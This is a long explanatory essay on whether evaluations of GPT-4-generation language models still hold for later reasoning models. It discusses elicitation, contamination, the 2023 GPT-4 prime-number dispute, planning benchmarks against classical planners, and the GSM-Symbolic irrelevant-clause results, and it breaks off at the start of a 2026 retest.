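# Whether evaluations of GPT-4-generation models carry over to later reasoning models

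## What changed after GPT-4, and what it takes for a result to carry over

Much of what people believe about the abilities, limits and dangers of language models rests on evaluations of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and of its contemporaries, such as GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Llama 3. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, the first reasoning model. Developers train reasoning models to write out a long stretch of working before they answer, and the leading models since o1 have worked this way. An older result carries over to one of these models if it still holds, in direction and rough size, even though nobody measured it on that model. Readers have to judge this separately for each finding.

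The older results are still in wide use. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, searched PubMed, the main index of medical research, for studies that applied a named language model to a biomedical task. Among the 50 most used models, GPT-4 made up 27.8% of mentions and GPT-4o another 14.8%. In 42% of mentions, the vendor had already withdrawn the model when the study was published or had scheduled its withdrawal within two years.

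A doctor who reads that GPT-4o gives poor health advice is probably reading about a system that patients no longer use. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, according to the blog post *Nothing Lasts Forever*. That same month, Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026) pointed to an Oxford study of this kind, which had tested GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Cohere's Command R+. ChatGPT by then ran on GPT-5.2. A regulator has the opposite worry, that a reassuring result about what GPT-4o could not do no longer holds and nobody has noticed. A researcher who cites the old number as a fact about "language models" may also be repeating something that is no longer true. Still, discarding the old literature would be a mistake. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) retested 50 widely cited findings and found that 44% had expired, so more than half survive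 at least in part.

### How each generation arrives at an answer

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a model that was first pre-trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in documents, then fine-tuned with human feedback to give the kind of answers people want. To answer a question, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Each token gets roughly the same amount of computation, so a model that starts its answer with "No" has chosen that answer in a single step. Users got around this by asking the model to think step by step. It then wrote a chain of thought, which is intermediate text that it could use in computing every later token. Whether a GPT-4-generation model wrote one depended on the prompt and on its fine-tuning.

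Reasoning models get the habit from training. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, published a detailed recipe. The Chinese company took a pre-trained model and gave it mathematics problems with definite answers and programming problems with test cases, so that a simple rule could mark every attempt and no person had to judge. It then applied reinforcement learning, which makes the attempts that earn a reward more likely in future. For each question the model wrote 16 attempts. A correct answer earned a reward, as did putting the reasoning in the required format, and the training compared each attempt with the other fifteen:

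$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Here r_i is the reward of attempt i, and A_i sets how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of that attempt's text. Suppose four of the sixteen attempts are right, and each right attempt gets a reward of 1 and each wrong one 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so A_i is +1.73 for each right attempt and −0.58 for each wrong one. When all sixteen are right, or all are wrong, the rewards do not differ, so the model learns nothing from the question.

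The model's attempts grew steadily longer and it rechecked its work more and more often, even though this rule doesn't reward length or any particular style of reasoning. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a contest for strong American high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Partway through training, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and length jumped.

OpenAI disclosed less about how it made o1, but its *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports the same pattern. Accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and with a larger thinking budget, the amount of text or computation a model may use on one task before it must answer. On the 2024 AIME, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems. o1 solved 74% with one attempt per problem, 83% when its most common answer out of 64 attempts was used, and 93% when a learned scoring function chose among 1,000 attempts.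 Adding computation brings diminishing returns. OpenAI plotted computation on a logarithmic scale, so equal steps along that axis multiply the amount used. One analysis listed on the website *Reasoning Model Evaluations* found that the accuracy of the smaller o1-mini flattened at about 70% once the budget passed roughly 130,000 tokens.

By December 2026, the leading models are far more capable than o1. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September launch page for the model, reports that it scored 98% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and helped solve open problems in mathematics. OpenAI has since followed it with GPT-6.2 Astra.

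### What an evaluation result states

The result "GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems" describes how one snapshot of the model (a dated, fixed version, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06) performed on a particular set of tasks, with a particular elicitation set-up and scoring rule, on a certain date. Elicitation covers everything an evaluator does to get a model's best performance: the prompt wording, the thinking budget, the number of attempts, any tools, and the scaffold (software that gives the model memory and a loop in which to act).

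The set-up can matter as much as the model, so a score reported without its set-up may reveal little about the model. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar games without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same games in two scaffolds. In the standard scaffold, where the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, it scored 62.7% at the highest reasoning effort. In a scaffold that preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, it scored 98.6% at that effort and 99.9% at a lower one. Scores in the standard scaffold also varied widely with reasoning effort, but did not rise steadily with it: 35.2% with effort set to "none", 17.5% at low effort, and 62.7% at the maximum.

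Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, attributes part of the problem to grammar. The statement that GPT-4o scored 68% when queried in September 2024 stays true, but the statement that large language models score 68% may not, because the models it covers keep changing. Many studies don't give readers enough detail to reconstruct the dated statement. Iacono audited 40 studies, and seven identified the exact build of the model they tested. The 40 were chosen for variety, so they don't represent the whole field.

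### The three premises of the inference

Someone who moves from "GPT-4o failed at this" to "today's models fail at this" relies on three premises:

- the new model's ability at the task is similar to the old one's;
- the old set-up draws that ability out of the new model equally well;
- the test still measures the same thing.

The AIME scores show that the assumption of similar ability can be badly wrong, and so do results on planning puzzles. But the first reasoning models did not improve at everything. When OpenAI had people compare anonymous answers, they preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o by a large margin in mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not on some language tasks. *Reasoning Model Evaluations* lists more cases. On GAIA, a test of general assistant work, o1-mini got 37% and GPT-4o 35%, and on a grammar-learning task, using a chain of thought made o1-preview do worse. The site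 also warns of selection bias, because researchers tend to test where they expect gains and may not publish null results. All of this evidence is about the first reasoning models and is now dated too. It still supports a prior expectation that findings about mathematics or code are less likely to carry over than findings about prose style.

Evaluators wrote many of their tools for models that answered immediately. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) describes a test program that set a deadline for each reply but no limit on its length, so models that wrote a long reasoning trace before answering ran past the deadline. If an evaluator marks such a run as wrong, the score reflects the time limit rather than the model's ability to answer. The researchers could not confirm that the deadline had caused their earlier failures, in part because the provider had withdrawn those models.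 Ten of the fifteen models in the study were unavailable within about ten weeks.

ARC-AGI-3 also provides a more serious example. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a predecessor of GPT-6 Astra, scored 7.8% in the official scaffold, which discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI objected and ran the test with the reasoning kept. ARC Prize defended its standard set-up as the fair way to compare developers, which it may well be, but the 7.8% score was close to useless for judging what GPT-5.6 Sol could do.

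Tests also become less useful over time. Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, collected the scores that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published on 52 benchmarks, or standard test sets. At least one company's models had reached 80% on 27 of them, and 60% of the benchmarks still below that mark dated from 2025. A test is saturated when scores are so high that they no longer distinguish between models. A high score may also come from contamination, the presence of the test questions or close copies in the training data. In a talk on evaluating language models, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) reported that GPT-4 had perfect results on coding problems from before 5 September 2021 and solved none from after that date, so the benchmark was presumably measuring memory on the older problems.

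### Why a success proves more than a failure

If a model solves a problem that it could not have solved by luck or from memory, it has the ability, however odd the set-up. A failure shows only that the model did not solve the problem with that prompt, budget and scaffold. The 62.7% and 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra are both accurate measurements, but only the higher one approximates what the model can do.

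A failure is therefore stronger evidence that a model lacks an ability if the evaluator tried hard to elicit it. Failing with one prompt and a short time limit establishes very little, but if the model still fails after several prompts, with a generous thinking budget and a suitable scaffold, that is decent evidence. A failure by GPT-4o is weaker evidence about a later model than about GPT-4o itself. GPT-4o might have managed the task with better elicitation, and even if it lacked the ability, the later model may have it.

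An older model's successes are more likely than its failures to carry over to later models, with two qualifications. First, the success has to be real, which a contaminated or badly designed test can't guarantee. Second, this difference applies to abilities, not to behaviour, meaning what a model actually does with a given prompt. A model that refuses a dangerous request may still comply with a rewording of it, and a developer can change how a model responds without changing what it is able to do.

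### Was GPT-4 getting worse? The prime-number dispute of 2023

A dispute in the summer of 2023 was about this difference. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. One test asked 500 questions such as "Is 17077 a prime number?" and instructed the models to reason step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. GPT-4's average reply shrank from 821 characters to about 4, and Chen and colleagues suggested that the June version had stopped following the step-by-step instruction and just answered "No".

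The press covered the result immediately. Confino (2023), in *Over just a few months, ChatGPT went from correctly answering a simple math problem…*, described it as though the researchers had repeatedly asked the model about a single number. Zou was more careful than the headline writers, and told Scientific American, in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it was very hard to say whether GPT-4 was getting better or worse in general.

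Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, noticed that all 500 numbers in the test data were prime. A model that calls every number prime gets full marks on such a test, but only half marks on one with as many composite numbers. They therefore tested GPT-4 on 500 composites in the same range, each the product of two primes, with no factor below 30 that would give the answer away. The March version called nearly every number prime, the June version called nearly every number composite, and neither was checking. In one March reply, the model listed the primes it would have to divide 19997 by and declared that none of them divided it, without carrying out a single division. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that GPT-4 had switched from guessing prime to guessing composite, and that neither version could test for primes.

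They had a similar complaint about the programming test, where the share of GPT-4's answers that passed as submitted had dropped from 52% to 10%. The June version had begun to put formatting marks around its code. Chen and colleagues submitted replies to the online judge of LeetCode, a site of programming exercises, without removing these marks, so even a correct program with the marks around it counted as a failure.

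The reply is convincing on the narrow point that the 97.6% score did not demonstrate the ability and the 2.4% score did not demonstrate its loss. But Chen and colleagues were still right that something had changed and that users needed to watch for it. Narayanan and Kapoor granted this, acknowledging that a product built on GPT-4 can break just as badly when the model's behavior shifts as when it loses an ability.

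They argued that capability should stay the same between snapshots, because a model acquires its capabilities in pre-training, which developers do once, and later fine-tuning mostly brings them out or suppresses them. That rule was sensible for GPT-4 but is less reliable now. DeepSeek's later training took place entirely after pre-training, and it raised the AIME score by 62 percentage points. The reinforcement learning may only have brought out capabilities the pre-trained model already had. But when the research group Epoch AI let GPT-4o use as much computation as o1-preview on graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o improved but stayed well behind, according to *Reasoning Model Evaluations*. Either way, two models with the same pre-training can now perform very differently, so a result from one needs to be checked on the other.

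## Planning puzzles: from failure to parity with specialised programs

In 2023 and 2024, planning was one of the best-documented weaknesses of language models. Researchers had recorded thousands of automatically checked failures and had an explanation that seemed to apply to language models in general. Reasoning models have since scored far higher, contradicting much of that explanation.

### Blocksworld and its disguised version

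Planning here means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a given starting state to a goal. The standard toy problem is Blocksworld, in which a hand that can hold one block at a time rearranges blocks on a table. Suppose block C sits on block A, block B stands by itself, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The shortest plan has six steps:

1. unstack C from A
2. put C down on the table
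3. pick up B
4. stack B on C
5. pick up A
6. stack A on B

Even a puzzle with three blocks requires some looking ahead. A solver who puts A on B as soon as A is free has to undo the move, because B can't go onto C while A is on top of it.

Researchers write such problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A domain file lists the facts that can be true and the available actions, and a problem file gives the objects, the starting state and the goal. Stacking one block on another looks like this:

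```
(:action stack
  :parameters (?x ?y)
  :precondition (and (holding ?x) (clear ?y))
  :effect (and (on ?x ?y) (clear ?x) (handempty)
               (not (holding ?x)) (not (clear ?y))))
```

To stack x on y, the hand must be holding x and y must be clear, meaning nothing is on top of it. Afterwards x is on y, the hand is empty and y is no longer clear. Because these rules are exact, a program can check any proposed plan step by step, and specialised programs called classical planners can search for a valid plan.

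A classical planner doesn't care what the actions and facts are called. Mystery Blocksworld therefore keeps every rule and changes only the words:

| Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|
| pick up a block from the table | attack |
| unstack a block from another | feast |
| put down a block | succumb |
| stack a block on another | overcome |
| the block is clear | province |
| the block is on the table | planet |
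| the hand is empty | harmony |
| the hand holds the block | pain |
| A is on B | A craves B |

The plan above becomes: feast C from A, succumb C, attack B, overcome B from C, attack A, overcome A from B.

### The argument from approximate retrieval

PlanBench is a set of planning tests that a group at Arizona State University first released in 2022. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reported the scores of ten GPT-4-generation models on PlanBench's 600 Blocksworld problems, which have three to five blocks and need 2 to 16 steps. Without a worked example in the prompt, GPT-4 solved 210 problems (35%) and GPT-4o solved 213. The best model, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 376 (63%). On the Mystery version, GPT-4 solved one of the 600 problems, Llama 3.1 405B solved five, and most models solved none. A worked example helped a little, but no model reached 5%.

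Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that these models plan by approximate retrieval, meaning that a model produces text that resembles the plans in its training data and doesn't work out what each action would do. A system that applied the rules should do about equally well on both versions, because they are the same problem. To test whether the strange vocabulary was merely confusing the model, the group gave GPT-4 a dictionary from the Mystery terms back to blocks and hands. GPT-4 still reached only 10%. Language models are good translators, so the dictionary should have nearly closed the gap if vocabulary had been the only obstacle.

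This was a strong argument about GPT-4. The printed prompts do ask only for the actions, which leaves a GPT-4-generation model little room to work anything out, but the group had already found that step-by-step prompting failed to scale to larger problems. The argument was much weaker as a claim about every future language model, because it included no reason why different training could not teach a model to apply the rules.

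### o1-preview on the same problems

The group ran the retest itself, within about a week of o1-preview's release in September 2024. The new model solved 587 of the 600 plain problems (97.8%) and 52.8% of the Mystery ones. Valmeekam and colleagues also made a version that used random strings as names, in case the training data included the Mystery wording. o1-preview solved 37.3% of those problems, while earlier models had solved none.

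They then gave o1-preview 110 plain Blocksworld problems that needed at least 20 steps. Its score fell to 23.6%, and most of the problems it solved needed fewer than 28 steps. Of 100 problems with impossible goals, it recognised 27 as unsolvable and produced a complete, necessarily wrong plan for 54. When the problems used random names, it also declared 11.5% of the solvable ones impossible. The group noticed that o1-preview's hidden reasoning seemed to stop growing at a certain length, so a cap on its reasoning may have lowered some of these scores.

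o1-preview also cost far more than GPT-4, at $42.12 per hundred problems compared with $1.80. Fast Downward, a widely used classical planner, solved all 600 problems on a personal computer in about a quarter of a second each, while o1-preview took an average of 40 seconds per problem on the plain version.

*Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024), a fuller study by the same group, found the same unevenness in other domains. o1-preview solved 94% of problems in Logistics, a package-delivery domain, but 52% when the names were random. It solved 12.7% in Sokoban, where an agent pushes boxes around a cramped grid. The group judged, fairly, that o1's gains were large but neither general nor robust. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (Goebel and Zips, 2025) found similar unevenness across five domains. o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its thinking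 mode each solved 63% of the problems, while Fast Downward solved 98%. Both models solved every problem in Blocksworld but 5% of those in Tidybot, a household-robot domain.

### 360 new tasks against the best planners

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) challenges the old conclusion most directly, and its latest version includes models from 2026. It tests models on 360 newly generated tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The tasks are far bigger than PlanBench's, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld and some plans of more than 1,000 steps. Each model received the PDDL files, two worked examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt per task and no tools. A task counted as solved only if VAL, a standard plan checker, accepted the plan.

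For comparison, Corrêa and colleagues ran three classical planners, LAMA, DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, with 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. LAMA is the usual baseline in this literature, and the other two each won a track of the 2023 competition. To obfuscate the tasks, they replaced every name with a random string, which does not affect the planners.

| | Solved, meaningful names | Solved, random names |
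|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

The test used snapshots of GPT-4.1 from April 2025 and GPT-5 from August 2025. Unlike GPT-4.1, GPT-5 was trained to reason at length before answering, and Corrêa and colleagues think that this training probably explains the jump from 20 solved tasks to 205. Some of the valid plans are very long, including one by GPT-5 for an elevator problem that has 1,729 steps.

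The top result is better described as parity than victory. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 11 more tasks than Scorpion Maidu, with one attempt at each, and its lead comes from two domains with repetitive plans, Childsnack (making sandwiches for children with allergies) and Spanner (collecting tools to tighten nuts). It solved 89 tasks in those two domains, compared with the planner's 53. In the other six, it solved 156 to the planner's 181, and in Rovers, which involves coordinating planetary vehicles, it solved about half as many as the planner.

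The column for random names matters more for the retrieval argument. GPT-4.1 solved no tasks when the names were random, while DeepSeek-R1 solved 41% fewer than with meaningful names, GPT-5 26% fewer and Gemini 3.1 Pro 6% fewer. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote much longer chains of thought with random names. These drops show that meaningful names help, and *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) concludes from similar drops that recent progress rests on knowledge of the world and not on symbolic search. But knowledge of what trucks and elevators do can't easily explain 231 valid plans written in random strings.

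### Could the models be remembering?

Contamination is the main alternative explanation for the improvement. Blocksworld is decades old, and PlanBench's problems had been public for two years when o1 appeared. Goebel and Zips worried about this, partly because even some models without a reasoning phase scored perfectly in their elevator domain. New tasks rule out memorised answers, but a model may still have memorised the domain and a good method for solving its problems.

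Corrêa and colleagues checked the reasoning that Gemini 3.1 Pro displayed on the obfuscated tasks for signs that it recognised the domains. The model consistently identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, even though every name was a random string, but it never identified the other four domains. In the results by domain, hiding the names lowered the total by seven in both groups, from 104 to 97 in the four recognised domains and from 141 to 134 in the four unrecognised ones. If the score depended on recognition, the drop should have been larger in the unrecognised domains.

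This check isn't conclusive, because Gemini displays only a summary of its reasoning, which may leave things out. The model has also clearly learned some standard methods. In Blocksworld, for example, it often puts every block on the table and then builds the goal towers from scratch. But recalling this method isn't enough to solve a large problem, because the model must also keep track of every block over hundreds of moves without making an illegal one.

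In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) went beyond renaming and recast Blocksworld as a puzzle about detaching and reattaching nodes in a graph, with no mention of blocks or towers. Gemini 3 Pro still solved large instances, although it began to fail at smaller sizes. When it succeeded, its reasoning grew in proportion to the length of the shortest plan, at about 47 tokens per step. A model that works through the moves one by one would show this pattern. Contamination probably explains part of the improvement, but I would be surprised if it explained most of it.

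### Finding the shortest plan

Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan. They say classical planners still have a decisive advantage in optimal planning, which is harder because it demands a shortest plan. In a partial exception, Bohnet and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro produced shortest plans for some Blocksworld problems with more than 100 goal blocks. A classical planner that guarantees shortest plans solved none of the problems in the study.

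That planner had only 60 seconds per problem, however, and the problems had an unusually convenient structure. In most of them no two goal blocks started in the same tower, so the length of the shortest plan follows from a formula:

$$C_{opt} = \sum_{b \in T} 2 \cdot \text{depth}(b) + 2(|T| - 1)$$

Each block on top of a goal block takes two actions to remove, and each goal block after the first takes two to place. With three goal blocks under ten covering blocks in total, the shortest plan has 2 × 10 + 2 × 2 = 24 actions. A solver can find it by uncovering the goal blocks one at a time, without comparing alternatives. Even so, in the series that increased the number of goal blocks, Gemini 3 Pro solved about 58% of the problems and found a shortest plan for 21%. When each tower held two goal blocks, the share with a shortest plan fell to 10%. Classical planners therefore keep their advantage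 in optimal planning, except in a narrow class of problems. A language model still can't guarantee that its plan is the shortest.

### What is left of the old claim

These results refute the claim that language models cannot solve these problems, or can do so only when the names give the answer away. They do not refute the objection that language models cannot guarantee a valid plan. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 tasks, and a user without a plan checker could not have told its invalid plans from its valid ones. A classical planner may run out of time, but it doesn't return an invalid plan.

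Adding a checker largely fixes this. When Valmeekam and colleagues sent a checker's error reports back to o1-preview and let it try again, its score on the long Blocksworld problems rose from 24% to 98% within seven rounds. The cost of the 110 problems rose from $52 to $139. The language model can also write the PDDL and leave the search to a classical planner. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) did this with GPT-5.4, and the model's score on Mystery Blocksworld rose from 33% to 100%.

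GPT-5.4's 33% is surprisingly low, since Gemini 3 Flash scored 97% unaided on the same test. GPT-5-mini graded the answers, but its repeated gradings of GPT-5.4's answers differed by only 6 points, too little to explain the gap. The set-up is a more likely cause than the model's ability, because GPT-5-mini, a smaller and older model, averaged 77% unaided across four PlanBench domains, while GPT-5.4 averaged only 28%. Anyone who tested only GPT-5.4 in this way could have concluded that language models still can't plan.

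Models now depend less on meaningful names, but the dependence persists in some reasoning models. Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, replaced the names in Blocksworld with random English words. DeepSeek-R1's success rate fell from 89% to 56%, and that of OpenAI's o4-mini from 92% to 44%. They then trained a small language model to invent names that cause failures, which lowered the rates to 33% and 40%. When asked what the invented names stood for, DeepSeek-R1 mostly worked them out, and in a simple navigation task it then planned well using its own translation. GPT-4 had failed even when given the dictionary. Both attacked models date from 2025, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's small losses suggest that the effect may be smaller in newer models. Names also matter to systems built around a language model. *GenePlan* (2026) describes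 one such system, an evolutionary planner that nearly matched Fast Downward on plan quality (0.91 against 0.93) but did far worse without meaningful names.

The objection about cost still fully applies. The classical planners in Corrêa and colleagues' comparison ran on a single processor core and typically finished within seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics-processor memory to run. For a problem already written in PDDL, a classical planner is usually the sensible choice. The comparison does not show whether later models, like o1-preview, fail to recognise most unsolvable problems, because it counted valid plans.

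Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (October 2026), still cite a 2023 PlanBench paper for the old claim that frontier models solve fewer than 3% of standard PDDL benchmarks. Their own experiment used Qwen 2.5-72B, an older model without a trained reasoning phase. Its success rate on 40 Blocksworld problems fell from 67.5% to 40% as they replaced more of the names. That is useful evidence about Qwen 2.5-72B, but the claim about frontier models had by then been out of date for more than a year.

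## Likely wording and irrelevant details: one weakness that shrank, one that was partly the test's

In the planning tests, models did worse when random strings replaced familiar names. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) had already predicted effects of this kind in *Embers of Autoregression*. They reasoned that a system trained to predict the next word of internet text will favour likely text, even when likelihood has no bearing on the right answer. This weakness is smaller in reasoning models but has not disappeared. Models are also known to make mistakes when a problem includes irrelevant details, but that weakness is partly a fault in the test.

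### Decoding a message by counting letters

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?". You decode a message by counting back the same number of places, which works equally well for every message and every shift.

McCoy and colleagues took likely sentences from a news site, including "Are they now building a bridge of their own?". They made unlikely ones by swapping in improbable words and then shuffling the order, which turned that example into "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?". GPT-4 decoded 51% of the likely sentences and 13% of the unlikely ones. It could spell almost every word in a separate test, so trouble identifying individual letters doesn't explain the gap. Its mistakes were often fluent. One message, with a shift of 12, was about something that hadn't been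 planned from the beginning, and GPT-4 decoded it as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

The argument for expecting this uses Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{input}) \propto P(\text{input} \mid \text{output}) \times P(\text{output})$$

The first factor on the right is how well the coded message fits a candidate answer, and the second is how common that answer is in text. For a perfect decoder, the first factor is zero for every candidate except the right one, so the second makes no difference. A neural network never rules out the wrong answers completely. Suppose it estimates that the message fits the right answer nine times as well as some wrong answer, but the wrong answer is 100 times as common in English. The wrong answer then wins by 100 to 9. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a model's errors should look as if it did this calculation, not that it actually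 does.

They also predicted that models would do better at common tasks than at equally simple rare ones. GPT-4 was much better at a shift of 13 than at a shift of 2. A shift of 13 is popular in online forums for hiding spoilers, and it is about 60 times as common on the internet. GPT-4 could also multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but it failed when the numbers were 7/5 and 31.

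McCoy and colleagues argued that some things are harder for language models than others, and explicitly said they weren't claiming that the models can't do them. This is also why they could use very simple prompts. A weak prompt would be unfair in a test of whether a model can decode ciphers at all, but here both kinds of sentence came with the same prompt.

### o1 on the same tasks

The same researchers repeated part of the study on o1-preview in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024). They left out the tasks with the most examples because o1 was expensive to run.

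o1 no longer seemed to do worse on rare tasks. Five tasks each had a common and a rare version. In one, the model had to form an acronym from the first letter of each word (common) or the second (rare). Earlier models had done much better on the common version of at least some tasks, while o1 scored about the same on both versions.

o1 was still more accurate when the correct answer was more likely. On the cipher, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. Both figures are far higher than GPT-4's, but the gap between them is no smaller. The same pattern appeared in the other three tasks that varied the likelihood of the answer: decoding Pig Latin, reversing a list of words, and swapping each "a" or "the" with the word before it.

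McCoy and colleagues then asked whether the similar scores on common and rare tasks might reflect a ceiling effect. When a model gets nearly everything right, a difference in difficulty barely changes its score. Suppose a rare task cuts the odds of a right answer to a fifth. A model that scores 50% on the common version would score 17% on the rare one, but a model that scores 99.5% would drop only to 97.5%, which could be mistaken for noise.

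They checked in two ways, first by making the tasks harder. In the original sorting task, the first letter of each word was usually enough to put the list in order, so they wrote lists in which every word began with "i". On these lists, o1 did substantially better at alphabetical than at reverse alphabetical order. With ciphers, it handled shifts of 13 and 12 about equally well when the answer was a likely sentence, but did better with the common shift of 13 when the answer was less likely.

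Second, they counted the tokens in o1's hidden chain of thought. o1 scored 100% on the common version of the acronym task and 99.9% on the rare one, but used far more tokens on the rare one. The cipher task showed the same difference, while the other three showed almost none. So the effect of task rarity had shrunk a great deal and may have disappeared in some tasks, but judging by accuracy alone, it seemed to have disappeared in all of them.

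### Why the prediction lasted longer than the scores

GPT-4's 13% on unlikely sentences was a poor guide to o1's score, but the prediction that o1 would also find such sentences harder was correct. That prediction rests on pre-training on text prediction, which o1 very probably shares with GPT-4. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) calls this approach computational-level analysis, or explaining a system's behaviour by the problem its developers optimised it to solve. Developers optimise a reasoning model both to predict text and to reach correct answers, so it should be better at mechanical tasks and still lean towards likely text, as was the case with o1.

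This kind of prediction gives the direction of an effect but not its size, which a regulator or a doctor usually needs. It can also become too easy to defend, because its supporters can attribute any lack of difference in scores to a ceiling effect. The harder versions and the token counts matter because they could have shown the prediction to be wrong. If a later model showed no difference in accuracy on tasks it often got wrong, and no difference in the length of its reasoning, the prediction would be wrong for that model.

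The evidence from later models is thin. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (Musawi and Lu, 2025) reports a similar test with real and nonsense words. With a shift of 3, GPT-4o decoded every message made of real words but only 28% of those made of nonsense words. QwQ-32B, a small open reasoning model, often kept rechecking correct decodings of nonsense words, because they weren't real words, until it ran out of tokens. DeepSeek-R1 also rechecked its answer to the one decoding problem it was given, writing that it "does not make sense in English", but eventually decoded the message correctly. It then failed all five attempts at encoding a pair of nonsense words. The same pull towards likely text is visible in the chain of thought, although a single problem isn't enough to measure how strong it is.

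There is only a hint of the effect in a newer model. *Rashid* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.1 was asked to decipher and then translate enciphered text in Hindi, Telugu, Turkish and French. The model consistently guessed that the hidden language was English in all four cases. A bias towards the most common language would produce this result, but the test had no matching set of English messages for comparison. Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the original tasks on the leading models of 2026. Those models would probably score close to 100%, in which case only harder versions could show whether the effect survives.

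### Five small kiwis

The other finding comes from *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), a paper by researchers at Apple. They turned each of 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, into a template whose names and numbers could change. They then used the templates to generate 5,000 new questions and tested 25 models.

Their most striking result came from a further set, "No-Op", in which they added a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. Both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

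| | Without the extra clause | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Llama 3 8B (instruct) | 74.6% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 91.7% | 54.1% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Even putting eight solved versions of the same question in the prompt didn't help some models. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models match patterns instead of reasoning. In the training data, a remark that some of the fruit is different usually leads to a subtraction, so the models subtract.

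A model that leaves out the five small kiwis may instead be making a reasonable guess at what the questioner wanted, since people who write mathematics problems rarely mention such details for no reason. This can't excuse every error. Another question lists the current prices of some school supplies and asks what Liam should pay now, given that prices were 10% cheaper last year. o1-preview took 10% off the current prices, which is wrong. But if many of the clauses could be read two ways, part of the drop came from the wording of the questions.

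### The retest of March 2026

A retest in March 2026 was designed to separate these explanations. It tested GPT-4o (the August 2024 snapshot), Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 with the original prompt format, which included eight worked examples. Apple had released the GSM-Symbolic questions but not the No-Op ones, so the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write a new irrelevant clause for each of 1,000 questions. They discarded the malformed ones, which left 945.

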